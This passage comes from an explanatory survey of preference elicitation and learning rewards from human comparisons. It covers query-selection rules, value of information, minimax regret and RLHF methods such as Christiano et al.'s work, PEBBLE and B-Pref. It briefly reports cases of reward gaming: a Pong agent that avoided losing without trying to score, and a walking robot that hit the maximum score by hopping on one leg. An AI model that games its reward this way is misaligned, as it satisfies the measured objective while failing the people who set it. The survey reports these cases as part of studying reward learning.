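| A (4, 0) or B (0, 4) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| A (4, 0) or A again | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (4, 4) or (0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| (10, 0) or (0, 5) | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Volume removal scores the first two queries equally. The third is very easy for the owner because one run is better in both respects, but all three candidates predict her choice equally well, so the engineer learns nothing from the answer. In the fourth, the learner predicts that she will choose the faster run about two times out of three. The query therefore removes less volume than A versus B, but it carries 50% more information because the options are far enough apart that she will usually know which she prefers.

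Information gain can be used to identify easy questions only if the choice model accurately represents what the rater finds easy. The estimated information from A versus B is 0.04 bits if the engineer sets β to 0.25 and 0.67 bits if he sets it to 4, while the volume removed is 0.5 in both cases. *Asking Easy Questions* acknowledges that information gain depends on the choice model and suggests learning a separate model for each user.

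The owner should expect harder questions towards the end. As answers accumulate, the remaining candidates come to predict nearly the same probability p for any given answer, and the information gain is then approximately p(1 − p)/(2 ln 2) times the posterior variance of β w·ψ. The factor p(1 − p), which also appears in designs based on Fisher information, is 0.25 for an even choice and only about 0.02 when the rater is 98% sure, so the rule increasingly selects close choices.

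Both scores also count any reduction in uncertainty about the weights as progress, even if it would never change what the robot does. Decision-based rules are designed to correct this shortcoming.

### Does the greedy guarantee carry over?

*Asking Easy Questions* claimed that greedy information gain has the same kind of guarantee as volume removal because information gain is submodular, meaning that a query adds less on average when the learner already has the answers to others. In the journal article a year later, Bıyık and colleagues wrote that information gain has no such guarantee, because it is submodular but not adaptively submodular.

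Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the owner's weights are (0.8, 0.2) and gives the remaining 10% to (0.2, 0.8). A versus B then carries 0.24 bits. If she chooses A, as he expects, a second pair with the same feature differences carries only 0.03 bits. If she chooses B, he becomes less sure of her weights, and the second pair carries 0.58 bits. The average over her two possible answers is 0.12 bits, which is less than 0.24, so returns diminish on average. But the adaptive guarantee requires them to diminish after every answer, and they don't if she chooses B.

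Ordinary submodularity still gives a weaker guarantee for a learner that chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. If it chooses them greedily, it gets at least 63% of the information in the best list of the same length. This bound does not compare an adaptive learner with the best adaptive strategy. The lack of such a guarantee doesn't show that greedy information gain performs badly, and the guarantee for volume removal holds even for a learner that asks ten useless questions.

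The same gap affects another theorem in the journal article. Bıyık and colleagues argue that a learner should collect demonstrations before it asks any queries, because this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but seeing it first helps the learner choose better queries. The argument is sound for a single query, but for a series the proof also needs the queries chosen after the demonstrations to yield more information in total than those chosen before them. A greedy rule doesn't guarantee this because it maximises only the information from the next query, though starting with demonstrations is still a sensible policy.

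### The two rules in simulation and with people

Neither rule has a useful guarantee, so the case for information gain rests on experiments. Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules in four simulated tasks. One was an abstract linear system with six features, and the others were driving a car, tossing a capsule into a basket and reaching for a target with a Fetch robot arm. For each task they generated 500,000 random queries and selected the best question under each rule from this set. They repeated every experiment 100 times with randomly drawn true weights.

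Information gain raised alignment faster than volume removal in all four tasks. Adding an "About Equal" button helped volume removal considerably, partly because identical options no longer get the highest score, but information gain was still ahead. The simulated raters also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain, especially in the early queries. Although information gain chooses much better questions than random selection does, *Asking Easy Questions* reports that it reduces wrong answers only slightly compared with random queries. Much of the gap in wrong answers between information gain and volume removal therefore comes from volume removal asking unusually hard questions.

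Information gain had an advantage in these simulations because the raters followed exactly the choice model it uses to predict which questions are easy. Searching a large fixed set may also have hurt volume removal. If its earlier success depended on optimisers getting stuck before they reached nearly identical pairs, an exhaustive search would no longer avoid those pairs.

In the studies with people, fifteen participants did the driving and tossing tasks on a simulator, and twelve worked with a real Fetch arm. The experimenters first asked them to rank the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. Participants then answered 30 queries in each task, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each query. After every query, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice was and reported whether they could tell the two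 options apart.

Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks (p < .005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that they could not tell apart, a difference that was statistically significant in driving and tossing but not with the Fetch arm. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few people, but its direction matches the theory and the simulations. The result also suggests that the choice model, whatever its faults, predicts reasonably well which questions people find hard, at least over the first 15 queries.

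The experimenters also tested whether the easier questions led to better weights. They could not measure alignment directly, because nobody knows a real participant's true weights. Instead, at the end of the driving and tossing tasks, they showed each participant two trajectories, one optimised for the weights learned through information gain and the other for those learned through volume removal. They left out the Fetch arm because optimising its trajectories took too much computation. Participants significantly preferred the information-gain trajectory in both tasks (p < .05). This is weaker evidence than the ease ratings, since it rests on one judgement per person and task. The question was also somewhat leading, because participants rated their agreement with the statement that trajectory A, which came from information gain, matched their preferences better than trajectory B, and people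 tend to agree with statements put to them.

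## Which question most improves the decision?

The café owner wants the robot to drive well, and many different weights would make it drive the same way. Suppose the engineer has three delivery plans, scored as before for speed and distance from pedestrians. X = (5, 1) is fast, Y = (1, 5) stays well away from people, and Z = (3.5, 3.5) is a compromise. If the weights add to 1, X is best when the weight on speed is above 0.625, Y is best when it is below 0.375, and Z is best in between. Once the engineer knows which range the owner's weight falls in, a more precise estimate won't change the choice of plan.

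*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) gives two more reasons why making a good choice rarely requires knowing the whole utility function. People's preferences among options they can't have don't directly affect the choice, and a nearly optimal choice may be good enough if finding the best one would take many more questions.

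### The value of an answer

The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision from an answer. If x stands for any of the available plans, it is

VOI(Q) = Σ P(q | Q) max_x E[u(x) | q, Q] − max_x E[u(x)].

The last term is the expected utility of the best plan if the engineer has to choose now. The sum is what he can expect if he hears the answer first and then chooses. With the same three candidate pairs of weights as before, and β = 1, the plans compare as follows:

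| Plan | Utility at (0.8, 0.2) | Utility at (0.5, 0.5) | Utility at (0.2, 0.8) | Expected utility now | Expected utility after answer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (5, 1) | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.667 |
| Y (1, 5) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.333 |
| Z (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Without asking anything, the engineer should choose Z, which is worth 3.5. If he asks the owner to compare the fast run A with the slow run B, he should switch to X if she chooses A and to Y if she chooses B. Either switch gives him an option then worth 3.667, so the query is worth 0.167. Knowing her weights exactly would be worth 0.467, so one answer provides about a third of the possible improvement.

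Now suppose the compromise were slightly better, with Z = (4, 4). The answer to A versus B would still carry 0.39 bits of information about the weights, but it would be worth nothing, because neither answer raises the expected utility of X or Y above 3.667, and Z's is 4. A more lopsided question can change the decision. If the engineer offers (10, 0) against (0, 5) and the owner chooses the slower run, Y's expected utility rises to 4.10 and he should switch to it. She will choose it about a third of the time, so the question is worth 0.03.

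### A medical test case

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used the value of information to choose questions for pregnant women considering prenatal tests. A woman could have chorionic villus sampling (CVS), amniocentesis or no test, and could then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. CVS is riskier, but more accurate and possible earlier. The best choice depended heavily on how the woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, yet standard practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35.

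The model had 108 possible outcomes, each with its own utility between 0 and 1. Eliciting them all with von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles would take hours, because each outcome needs its own series of questions. Chajewska and colleagues instead began with a prior estimated from other women's utility functions and repeated four steps:

1. Find the best strategy for the current distribution over utility functions.
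2. Estimate the expected loss, which is how much worse this strategy is than the woman's own best one, averaged over the utility functions she might have.
3. Stop and recommend the strategy if the expected loss is below a threshold set in advance.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the distribution.

In the café example, the expected loss is 0.467 before the first question and 0.3 after either answer to A versus B.

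Each question offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes at stated odds. The odds could take any value, but the program only had to consider a few. Each strategy's expected utility changes in a straight line as the utility of one outcome rises, and Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question always tests a point where two of these lines cross. The two strategies are equally good at that point, so learning whether the woman's utility for the outcome is above or below it helps to choose between them.

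The test used 51 utility functions that an earlier study had recorded from pregnant women. Four-fifths of them were used to estimate the prior, and the rest to simulate answers. With the looser of two thresholds, the program asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. With the tighter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. The first questions were easy, because the odds were usually far from the point at which the woman would have no preference.

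Some recommendations were much worse than average. The largest loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold, more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. The stopping rule depends on the prior, so it may end the questions too early for a woman whose preferences are unlike those used to build the prior. The simulated women always answered in line with their recorded utilities, but Chajewska and colleagues note that a significant percentage of real people answer inconsistently even after training.

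### Looking past the next question

Chajewska and colleagues' program also chooses its questions greedily, looking only one step ahead, so it can miss a useful series of questions. With Z = (4, 4), neither one answer to A versus B nor two answers to pairs like it can change the plan. But if the owner chooses the faster run three times in a row, X's expected utility rises to 4.03 and the engineer should switch. The three questions together are worth about 0.02, but if these were the only pairs available, a greedy learner would never ask the first.

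*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives a clearer example. Six outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes (utility 0.9 to 1) and dislikes the other four (0 to 0.1), and each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one she loves. For each pair, one decision produces either outcome with equal probability. A seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome with a utility of about 0.75.

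Suppose she truthfully says that she loves the first outcome. Its partner could be the neighbour on either side, so the best gamble is worth only 0.725 and the safe outcome is still better. Boutilier points out that no single answer changes the decision, so a one-step learner recommends the safe outcome without asking anything. Yet two or three truthful answers identify the pair, and the matching gamble is worth 0.95. Boutilier deducts 0.02 per question, so the questions subtract about 0.05 on average from a gain of 0.20.

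He therefore treats the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for planning when the true state is hidden. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The system can ask a question, which costs something and may get a wrong answer, or make a decision, which ends the process. If P is the current distribution over utility functions and P_r is the distribution after answer r, the value of the best plan is

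V(P) = max{ max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ P(r | q, P) V(P_r) ] }.

EU(d, P) is the expected utility of deciding on d now, c(q) is the cost of question q, and γ is a discount factor. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of whatever the system might ask next. The system stops asking when no question is worth more than deciding immediately.

This formula is hard to solve because there are infinitely many utility functions and infinitely many odds to ask about. Boutilier approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function, fitted in advance. For a problem with four outcomes, the main part of the fitting took over three hours on a computer of the time. Choosing a question then took a few hundredths of a second. He called the results preliminary. Because the approximation was loose, the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical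 questions, and it sometimes kept asking when it already had enough information to decide. Planning ahead is most attractive when each question demands a lot of the user and the same decision problem will come up for many users, since the fitting needs to be done only once.

### Choosing without a prior

All these calculations need a prior, and the engineer may have no good basis for one. An alternative is to compare plans by their worst case. A plan's regret under a given set of weights is how much less utility it gives than the best available plan. Its maximum regret is its largest regret over all the sets of weights that remain possible, and the minimax-regret choice is the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

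In the original café example, X has a regret of 0 if the owner's weights are (0.8, 0.2), 0.5 if they are balanced and 2.4 if they are (0.2, 0.8). Y has the same regrets in reverse order. Z has a regret of 0.7 at either extreme and 0 in the middle, so the engineer should choose Z because its maximum regret, 0.7, is the smallest. Whatever the probabilities of the three candidate weights, Z is at most 0.7 worse than the owner's best plan. If the owner never makes mistakes and chooses A over B, the engineer can rule out (0.2, 0.8) and switch to X, which lowers the maximum regret to 0.5.

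Boutilier and colleagues argue that priors over utility functions are hard to construct, and that a good average does not help someone whose own result is poor. They report that clients using automated elicitation for procurement wanted guarantees about how much money they might be losing. But minimax regret is often criticised as too cautious. Another defect, which they acknowledge, is that an option nobody chooses can change which of the others has the lowest maximum regret. If the engineer adds a very fast plan, (7.5, 0), the maximum regret of Z rises to 2.5, while that of X stays at 2.4 and the new plan's is 2.7, so he should switch from Z to X.

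Maximum regret can also guide the questions. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) compared three rules for choosing standard gambles. The first picks the question whose less helpful answer lowers the maximum regret most. It often stalls, because if every question has one possible answer that wouldn't help, they all score zero, however useful the other answer would be. The second averages the improvement over both answers, but the best-scoring question may have a helpful answer that earlier answers have already ruled out. The user then gives the other answer, nothing changes, and the program asks the same question again. The third avoids this by weighting each answer by its probability. Those probabilities require a prior, but the prior affects only which questions the program asks, so a bad one may lead to more questions but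 doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Wang and Boutilier simulated an agent bidding for three goods at once, with 27 possible decisions. The worst-case rule always stalled within five questions, leaving an average upper bound on regret of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 40 questions, the averaging rule had lowered the bound to 0.18, which was worse than random questions achieved, and the probability-weighted rule had lowered it to 0.04. True regret was much lower than these bounds. With the probability-weighted rule, it fell below 0.1 after five questions and was near zero after 20.

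Boutilier and colleagues later applied the approach to car rental, with almost 62 billion combinations of features. Their most successful rule, called "current solution", compares the minimax-regret choice with the rival that would make the user regret it most. The next question is about whichever uncertain component of their two utilities has the widest range. In simulations, this reduced the maximum regret from 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% in 80 questions. A rule that always halved the widest range anywhere did much worse because it led to questions about cars that nobody could rent. Finding the exact minimax choice took 83 seconds per question, but a five-second limit hardly affected the results.

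The simulated users in both studies answered without error, and the guarantees depend on this. Mistakes also matter for an extension that Boutilier and colleagues propose but did not test, in which the user compares the current choice directly with its rival. In the café example, the owner would compare Z with X. If she never makes mistakes, this question has a value of information of 0.3, the same as A versus B. At β = 1, its value is only about 0.005, compared with 0.167 for A versus B. Even an owner with weights of (0.8, 0.2) prefers X to Z by only 0.7, so she would choose the worse plan a third of the time.

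### Regret between robot paths

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, applied regret to the kind of pairwise query used in robotics. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving task and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, because many different weights produced nearly the same path.

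They describe preferences by costs, so the best path has the lowest cost. If P is the best path for weights w_P, its regret under other weights w_Q is the ratio

r(w_P, w_Q) = (cost of P under w_Q) / (lowest possible cost under w_Q).

This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. To choose a query, the program finds the pair of weights that maximises

P(w_P) P(w_Q) [ r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P) ],

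and shows the user the best path for each. The probabilities come from the posterior, so the program looks for two plausible paths, each of which would be a costly mistake if the user preferred the other. Such paths usually differ clearly from the user's point of view, which should make the choice easier. If the engineer applied the same idea to the café plans, using differences in utility instead of ratios, he would show the owner X and Y. Their feature differences are exactly those of A and B, so this query is also worth 0.167.

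In simulations, the method learned the desired behaviour faster than earlier techniques and produced easier queries. The simulated users made more mistakes when the options were similar, although the learner assumed a constant error rate. Wilde and colleagues did not test the method with people. Their score differs from the value of information because it compares only two paths at a time. With Z = (4, 4), the method would select X versus Y even though neither answer would change the plan.

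### Aiming at a treatment effect

Sometimes the questioner wants to estimate one particular quantity that depends on preferences. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, October 2026) considers two treatments for Parkinson's disease, dopamine agonists and levodopa. One may reduce tremor but harm cognition, so clinicians have to judge which overall outcome is better. The treatment effect for a given type of patient is the probability that a clinician would prefer a randomly drawn outcome under the first treatment to one under the second. If this probability is above one half, the first treatment is the better choice.

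Their method asks clinicians to compare pairs of outcomes, and selects the pair with the highest expected information gain about the treatment effect, averaged over the target patients. This can differ sharply from the information gain about the weights. In one of their examples, a treatment improves mobility in two equally common cases, but improves pain relief in one and worsens it by the same amount in the other. Asking only about pain relief would show how much it matters, but to a first approximation the two changes cancel in the average, so the answer gives no information about the treatment effect.

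The experiments used 2,000 simulated patients based on real records, 13 outcomes and a simulated clinician. Giordani and colleagues compared their method with random questions, with information gain about the whole utility function, and with a method that predicts the clinician's answers on the target patients' outcomes. These are the mean squared errors in the treatment effect after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000:

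| What the questions target | Tiny effect | Mild effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random questions) | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| The whole utility function | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Answers about target patients | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| The treatment effect | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

When the treatments were almost equally good, the three active methods did about equally well, because there was little left to learn. In the other cases, targeting the effect helped considerably. When the effect was mild, it also cut the regret of the resulting treatment decisions to about a quarter of the regret under general information gain.

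The method for learning the whole utility function ignores the target patients, so it asked the same questions and learned the same utility function in all three columns. Its error still rose from 1.3 to 18.3, because the same estimate can be good enough for some target patients and poor for others. Ordinary tests of accuracy would not reveal this, since with a mild effect the active methods predicted the clinician's answers to new comparisons almost equally well after 80 or more comparisons.

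These results come from a simulated clinician who follows the same type of choice model as the learner, and the researchers constructed the mild and strong effects themselves. Giordani and colleagues also warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients. A better estimate doesn't always improve the decision. If the treatment effect is known to be between 0.7 and 0.9, the first treatment is better whatever the exact figure, and more questions are useful only to someone who needs the figure itself, for example to report it.

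### One decision or many

The value of information is the right aim when the engineer knows which plans are available, has a reasonable prior and will use the answers once. If he can't defend a prior, or has promised a limit on the loss, minimax regret suits him better, as long as the rater's answers are reliable. Neither aim is enough if he plans to reuse the weights for decisions he can't yet describe.

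Suppose he had the better compromise, Z = (4, 4), and skipped A versus B because the answer was worth nothing. A month later, roadworks block Z and leave only X and Y. Both have an expected utility of 3, so he has to guess. An answer to A versus B would have let him choose a plan worth 3.667, a gain of 0.667. If he had known from the start about a 10% chance of roadworks, he could have valued the question at about 0.067 and asked it if the burden of asking was less than that.

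The same calculation works for any list of future decisions with rough probabilities. The engineer averages each question's value over the list, and questions about trade-offs that recur in many of the decisions score highest. If he can't make such a list, he can reasonably use information gain about all the weights instead, though it doesn't favor the trade-offs that will matter most. He should still test the learned weights by checking the routes they produce in new situations. As Wilde and colleagues point out, the error in the weights is the same number in every situation, so it can't show where the robot will drive badly.

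## How do comparisons train a policy in reinforcement learning?

So far, the engineer has had recorded runs to show and finished plans to choose from. In reinforcement learning, the robot has to produce its behaviour before anyone can judge it. An untrained policy chooses actions at random, so the first clips might show the robot jerking back and forth outside the café. When the owner chooses between two such clips, the engineer learns almost nothing about how she wants the robot to pass pedestrians.

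The estimate also affects which runs she sees next, because the program trains the policy on its current estimate and takes new clips from that policy. If her early answers happen to make the program predict a low reward for waiting at doorways, the policy stops waiting, so no new clips show it and she never gets the chance to correct the estimate. Wirth and colleagues point out that a rule for choosing queries must also balance exploration (trying unfamiliar behaviour) against exploitation (refining behaviour that already seems good), since the learner gets feedback only on what it asks about.

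### Three routes to a policy

Wirth and colleagues group the algorithms by what they learn from the rater's answers. Some learn a policy directly, some learn a preference model that predicts which of two options the rater would prefer, and some learn a utility function and then look for a policy that maximises it.

An algorithm that learns a policy directly searches for one that is more likely to produce the preferred trajectory than the rejected one. Even a tiny difference in probability would satisfy this condition, so in practice the algorithm is designed to make the difference large. When there are many preferences, it adds up a penalty for each one the policy violates. A choice between two excellent trajectories arguably should count more than a choice between two terrible ones, but Wirth and colleagues found that every available method weighted them equally. The methods compensated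 by mostly requesting comparisons of trajectories that were already among the best.

Abdelkareem and colleagues describe an early method that Aaron Wilson and colleagues published in 2012. It keeps a posterior over policies rather than over weights. For each query, it draws two policies from the posterior and runs both from the same starting state, and an evaluator chooses the better run. The likelihood depends on the distance between trajectories, so a policy gains probability if its behaviour is closer to the preferred run than to the other. This works only when a few continuous numbers describe the state. Later methods compare policies without measuring distances, but they can't reuse an answer about one pair of policies for another pair, so they need more queries.

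### Ranking actions

Fürnkranz and colleagues used a preference model in 2012. Their program starts from a state, tries each available action, follows the current policy to the end of each run, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. A label-ranking model, which orders a fixed set of labels (here the actions), extends these rankings to other states. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in each state, and the process repeats. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that a robot doesn't need exact utilities to choose an action, but that a model that names only the best action gives no guidance on which alternatives are worth exploring.

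Annotated chess games already contain feedback of this kind. Commentators rate moves on a scale from blunder to excellent and mark which side has the better position and how clearly, but their symbols don't give the chance of winning. When someone does supply numbers, they can be arbitrary. In the cancer-treatment problem mentioned earlier, the designers had given a patient's death a reward of −60.

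The framework also allows for pairs of runs that the rater can't compare. Suppose the café owner considers a hot lunch better than a cold one and a safe distance better than a close pass, but can't say whether heat or distance matters more. Two policies produce the four possible outcomes with these probabilities, which come from an abstract example in the paper:

| Outcome | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
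|---|---|---|
| Cold lunch, close pass | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hot lunch, close pass | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cold lunch, safe distance | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hot lunch, safe distance | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Policy 1 stochastically dominates policy 2, which means that for every outcome, it is at least as likely to achieve that outcome or a better one. It delivers a hot lunch 70% of the time against 50%, keeps a safe distance 70% of the time against 20%, and does both 50% of the time against 10%. Policy 1 is therefore better however the engineer weighs heat against distance. But if one policy always delivered hot lunches after close passes and the other always delivered cold lunches at a safe distance, neither would dominate. To choose between them, the engineer would need to know how much each concern counts, which a utility function specifies.

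### APRIL

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) learns a utility function from very few comparisons. Its motivating example is swarm robotics, where an expert can recognise good collective behaviour but can't write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do. In each round, the robot performs one new run, and the expert says whether that run is better than the best one so far.

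The utility is a weighted sum of features that no engineer has to choose. The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters of similar values, and each feature is the fraction of the run spent in one cluster. The policy is a small neural network. Akrour and colleagues predicted the expert's preferences from these features rather than from the network's parameters, because a tiny change in a parameter can turn a robot left instead of right at an obstacle and change the rest of the run.

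To choose the next run, they start from a rule called the expected utility of selection. If u is the feature vector of a possible new run and u* that of the best run so far, the score is

EUS(u) = E[max(w·u, w·u*)],

where the average covers all the weights that fit the earlier answers. In the café example, let the compromise Z = (3.5, 3.5) be the best run so far, with the same three candidate weights as before. A slightly improved compromise, (3.6, 3.6), scores 3.6. The fast run X = (5, 1) has an expected utility of only 3.0, but it scores (4.2 + 3.5 + 3.5)/3 = 3.73, because the owner can keep Z if she dislikes X. The rule therefore shows her X. It values unfamiliar behaviour for the chance that it is much better, which is how it handles exploration. It is a simplified value of information that assumes a truthful answer and a final choice between only these two runs.

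Computing the exact average takes too much computation when there are many features. Akrour and colleagues replaced it with two representative sets of weights, one for each possible answer, and estimated the probability of each answer from how easily its weights fit all the comparisons. In artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions, this approximation produced good queries, though it became less accurate as the dimensions increased.

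The full algorithm, APRIL, was then tested on two simulated tasks. In one, the policy sets a cancer patient's drug dose each month for a year, and the simulated expert prefers the run that ends with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. In the other, a car has to reach the top of a mountain. APRIL was compared with inverse reinforcement learning, which received an expert demonstration at the start and found an optimal policy after two rounds in the cancer task and about seven in the car task. APRIL matched it after 15 comparisons in both tasks. A general-purpose optimiser that used no model of the expert's preferences did not match it in either. The results are averages over 101 repetitions, but the simulated expert followed a fixed formula and never made a mistake.

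### Clips and a neural reward function

Five years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, extended the utility route to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari video games. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and does at each step and outputs a predicted reward, r̂. Three processes run at the same time:

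1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a rater, who picks one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The program trains the reward network on the answers collected so far, leaving out the "can't tell" ones.

Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips lasting one to two seconds each. Their experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the work of Akrour and colleagues, who showed whole trajectories, but took less than ten times as much human time. The clips usually began in different situations, a case that the survey by Wirth and colleagues treated as unsolved. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only what happened within the clip and to ignore how the agent had reached its starting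 situation.

The choice model is Bradley–Terry with β set to 1, and a clip's utility is the sum of its predicted rewards. The loss for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, and a tie counts as half an answer in favor of each clip. This is the same logistic regression as before, except that a network now computes the utilities.

### One gradient step

A reward function with two parameters is enough to show how training works. Suppose the predicted reward for each second is 0.6 × speed + 0.4 × distance from pedestrians. Clip A shows two seconds of fast driving close to people, with (speed, distance) scores of (2, 0) in both seconds. Clip B shows two seconds of slow driving farther away, with scores of (0, 1) and (0, 3). The total predicted reward is 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 for A and 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 for B, but the café owner prefers B.

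The model gave her answer a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^0.8) = 0.31, so the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. To reduce it, the program needs the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter:

gradient = −(1 − p) × (features of B − features of A) = −0.69 × (−4, 4) = (2.76, −2.76).

Gradient descent moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. With a learning rate of 0.05, they become (0.6 − 0.138, 0.4 + 0.138) = (0.462, 0.538). The totals are now 1.85 for A and 2.15 for B, the probability of her answer has risen to 0.58, and the loss has fallen to 0.55.

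With a neural network, the factor 1 − p stays the same, but the difference between the gradients of the two clips' total rewards replaces the feature difference. The loss pushes up the predicted reward of every second in B by the same amount and pushes down that of every second in A, because her answer contains no information about which second she liked. The network has to learn that from other clips in which similar moments appear alongside different ones.

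The factor 1 − p also explains why mistakes on easy questions are harmful. If the model is almost certain that A is better and the rater taps B by accident, 1 − p is nearly 1, and that answer changes the parameters more than almost any other. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. When one clip's total reward is 6 higher than the other's, this assumption reduces the factor for a wrong answer from nearly 1 to about 0.04.

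### What the labels achieved

These are the numbers of human answers in the main experiments:

| Task | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | Substantial learning on most games, better than training on the true score in one and failure to pass the first level in another |
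| Hopping robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Driving game, keeping level with other cars | 1,300 | Nearly level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

The raters saw less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the reward network estimated the reward for the rest. With 1,400 simulated answers, the robots did slightly better on average than when trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward guided the policy better because it assigned positive values to behaviour that usually comes before success.

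The human results are less certain because each came from a single training run. The contractors who did most of the rating were also told what counted as good, such as moving the hopping robot's centre to the right. As with the delivery routes in CRED, they were applying an assigned goal rather than their own preferences. The researchers rated the clips themselves for the last three tasks in the table, which had no existing reward function.

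### Choosing clips by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, used each network to predict the rater's answer, and kept the pairs for which the predictions varied most. This avoids the main defect of volume removal, because if both clips are identical, all three networks predict 0.5 and the variance is zero. If the networks instead give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the rater will choose the first clip, the variance is 0.11. Instead of ranking pairs, Xie and colleagues later asked the rater about a pair only if the split among their candidate reward functions exceeded a threshold.

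Christiano and colleagues tested whether this selection helped by repeating the training with random pairs. They used simulated answers, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for most of the Atari runs. In some tasks, selection by disagreement produced a worse policy than random selection. The researchers call their method a crude approximation and say the expected value of information would be a better basis for choosing queries. Three networks may also be too few to represent what the learner doesn't know, and they can disagree most about clips of situations that a good policy would never enter.

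The timing of the queries had a clearer effect. When raters answered all the queries at the start of training, the policy later reached situations that no rater had judged, and the reward network's predictions there were unreliable. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but made no attempt to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely. When the queries were spread throughout training, raters could correct such behaviour as it appeared. Queries were still more frequent at the beginning, when the network had been trained on the fewest comparisons.

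### PEBBLE and B-Pref

The next advances came mostly from better use of the agent's experience. To avoid useless early clips, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) has the agent practice before the rater's first question. During practice, the agent receives a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so it learns to move in many different ways that the rater can compare.

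PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour, because the predicted rewards attached to older experience go out of date whenever the reward network changes. PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step after each change, so it can use Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that needs less new experience. On three simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated answers performed as well as Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, given up to 2,100 answers, performed worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

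Active selection helped only on the hardest of the three tasks, a four-legged walker, where disagreement and entropy both beat random selection. Entropy selection chooses the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. It has the same weakness as volume removal, since nearly identical clips score highly. The simulated rater always picked the clip with the higher return, so the experiment couldn't show how often a person would misjudge such similar clips.

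Lee and colleagues also rated clips themselves and taught a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 answers. They used another 200 answers to correct a robot that had earned the maximum score on a standard walking task by hopping on one leg.

Simulated raters had become standard by then because they answer instantly and the experimenter knows their true reward function. To make them less perfect, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six types of rater. One always chooses the clip with the higher return. The others each have one departure from this behaviour:

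- random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1
- a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer
- a habit of skipping pairs in which neither clip shows anything good
- a habit of calling close pairs a tie
- extra attention to the end of each clip

PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method both learned efficiently from raters who answered correctly, skipped questions or declared ties. On the four-legged walker, raters who skipped or declared ties led to better results than one who always chose. Both methods often did poorly with the two raters who gave wrong answers. Results from a perfect simulated rater can therefore greatly overstate how well a method would learn from the same number of human answers.

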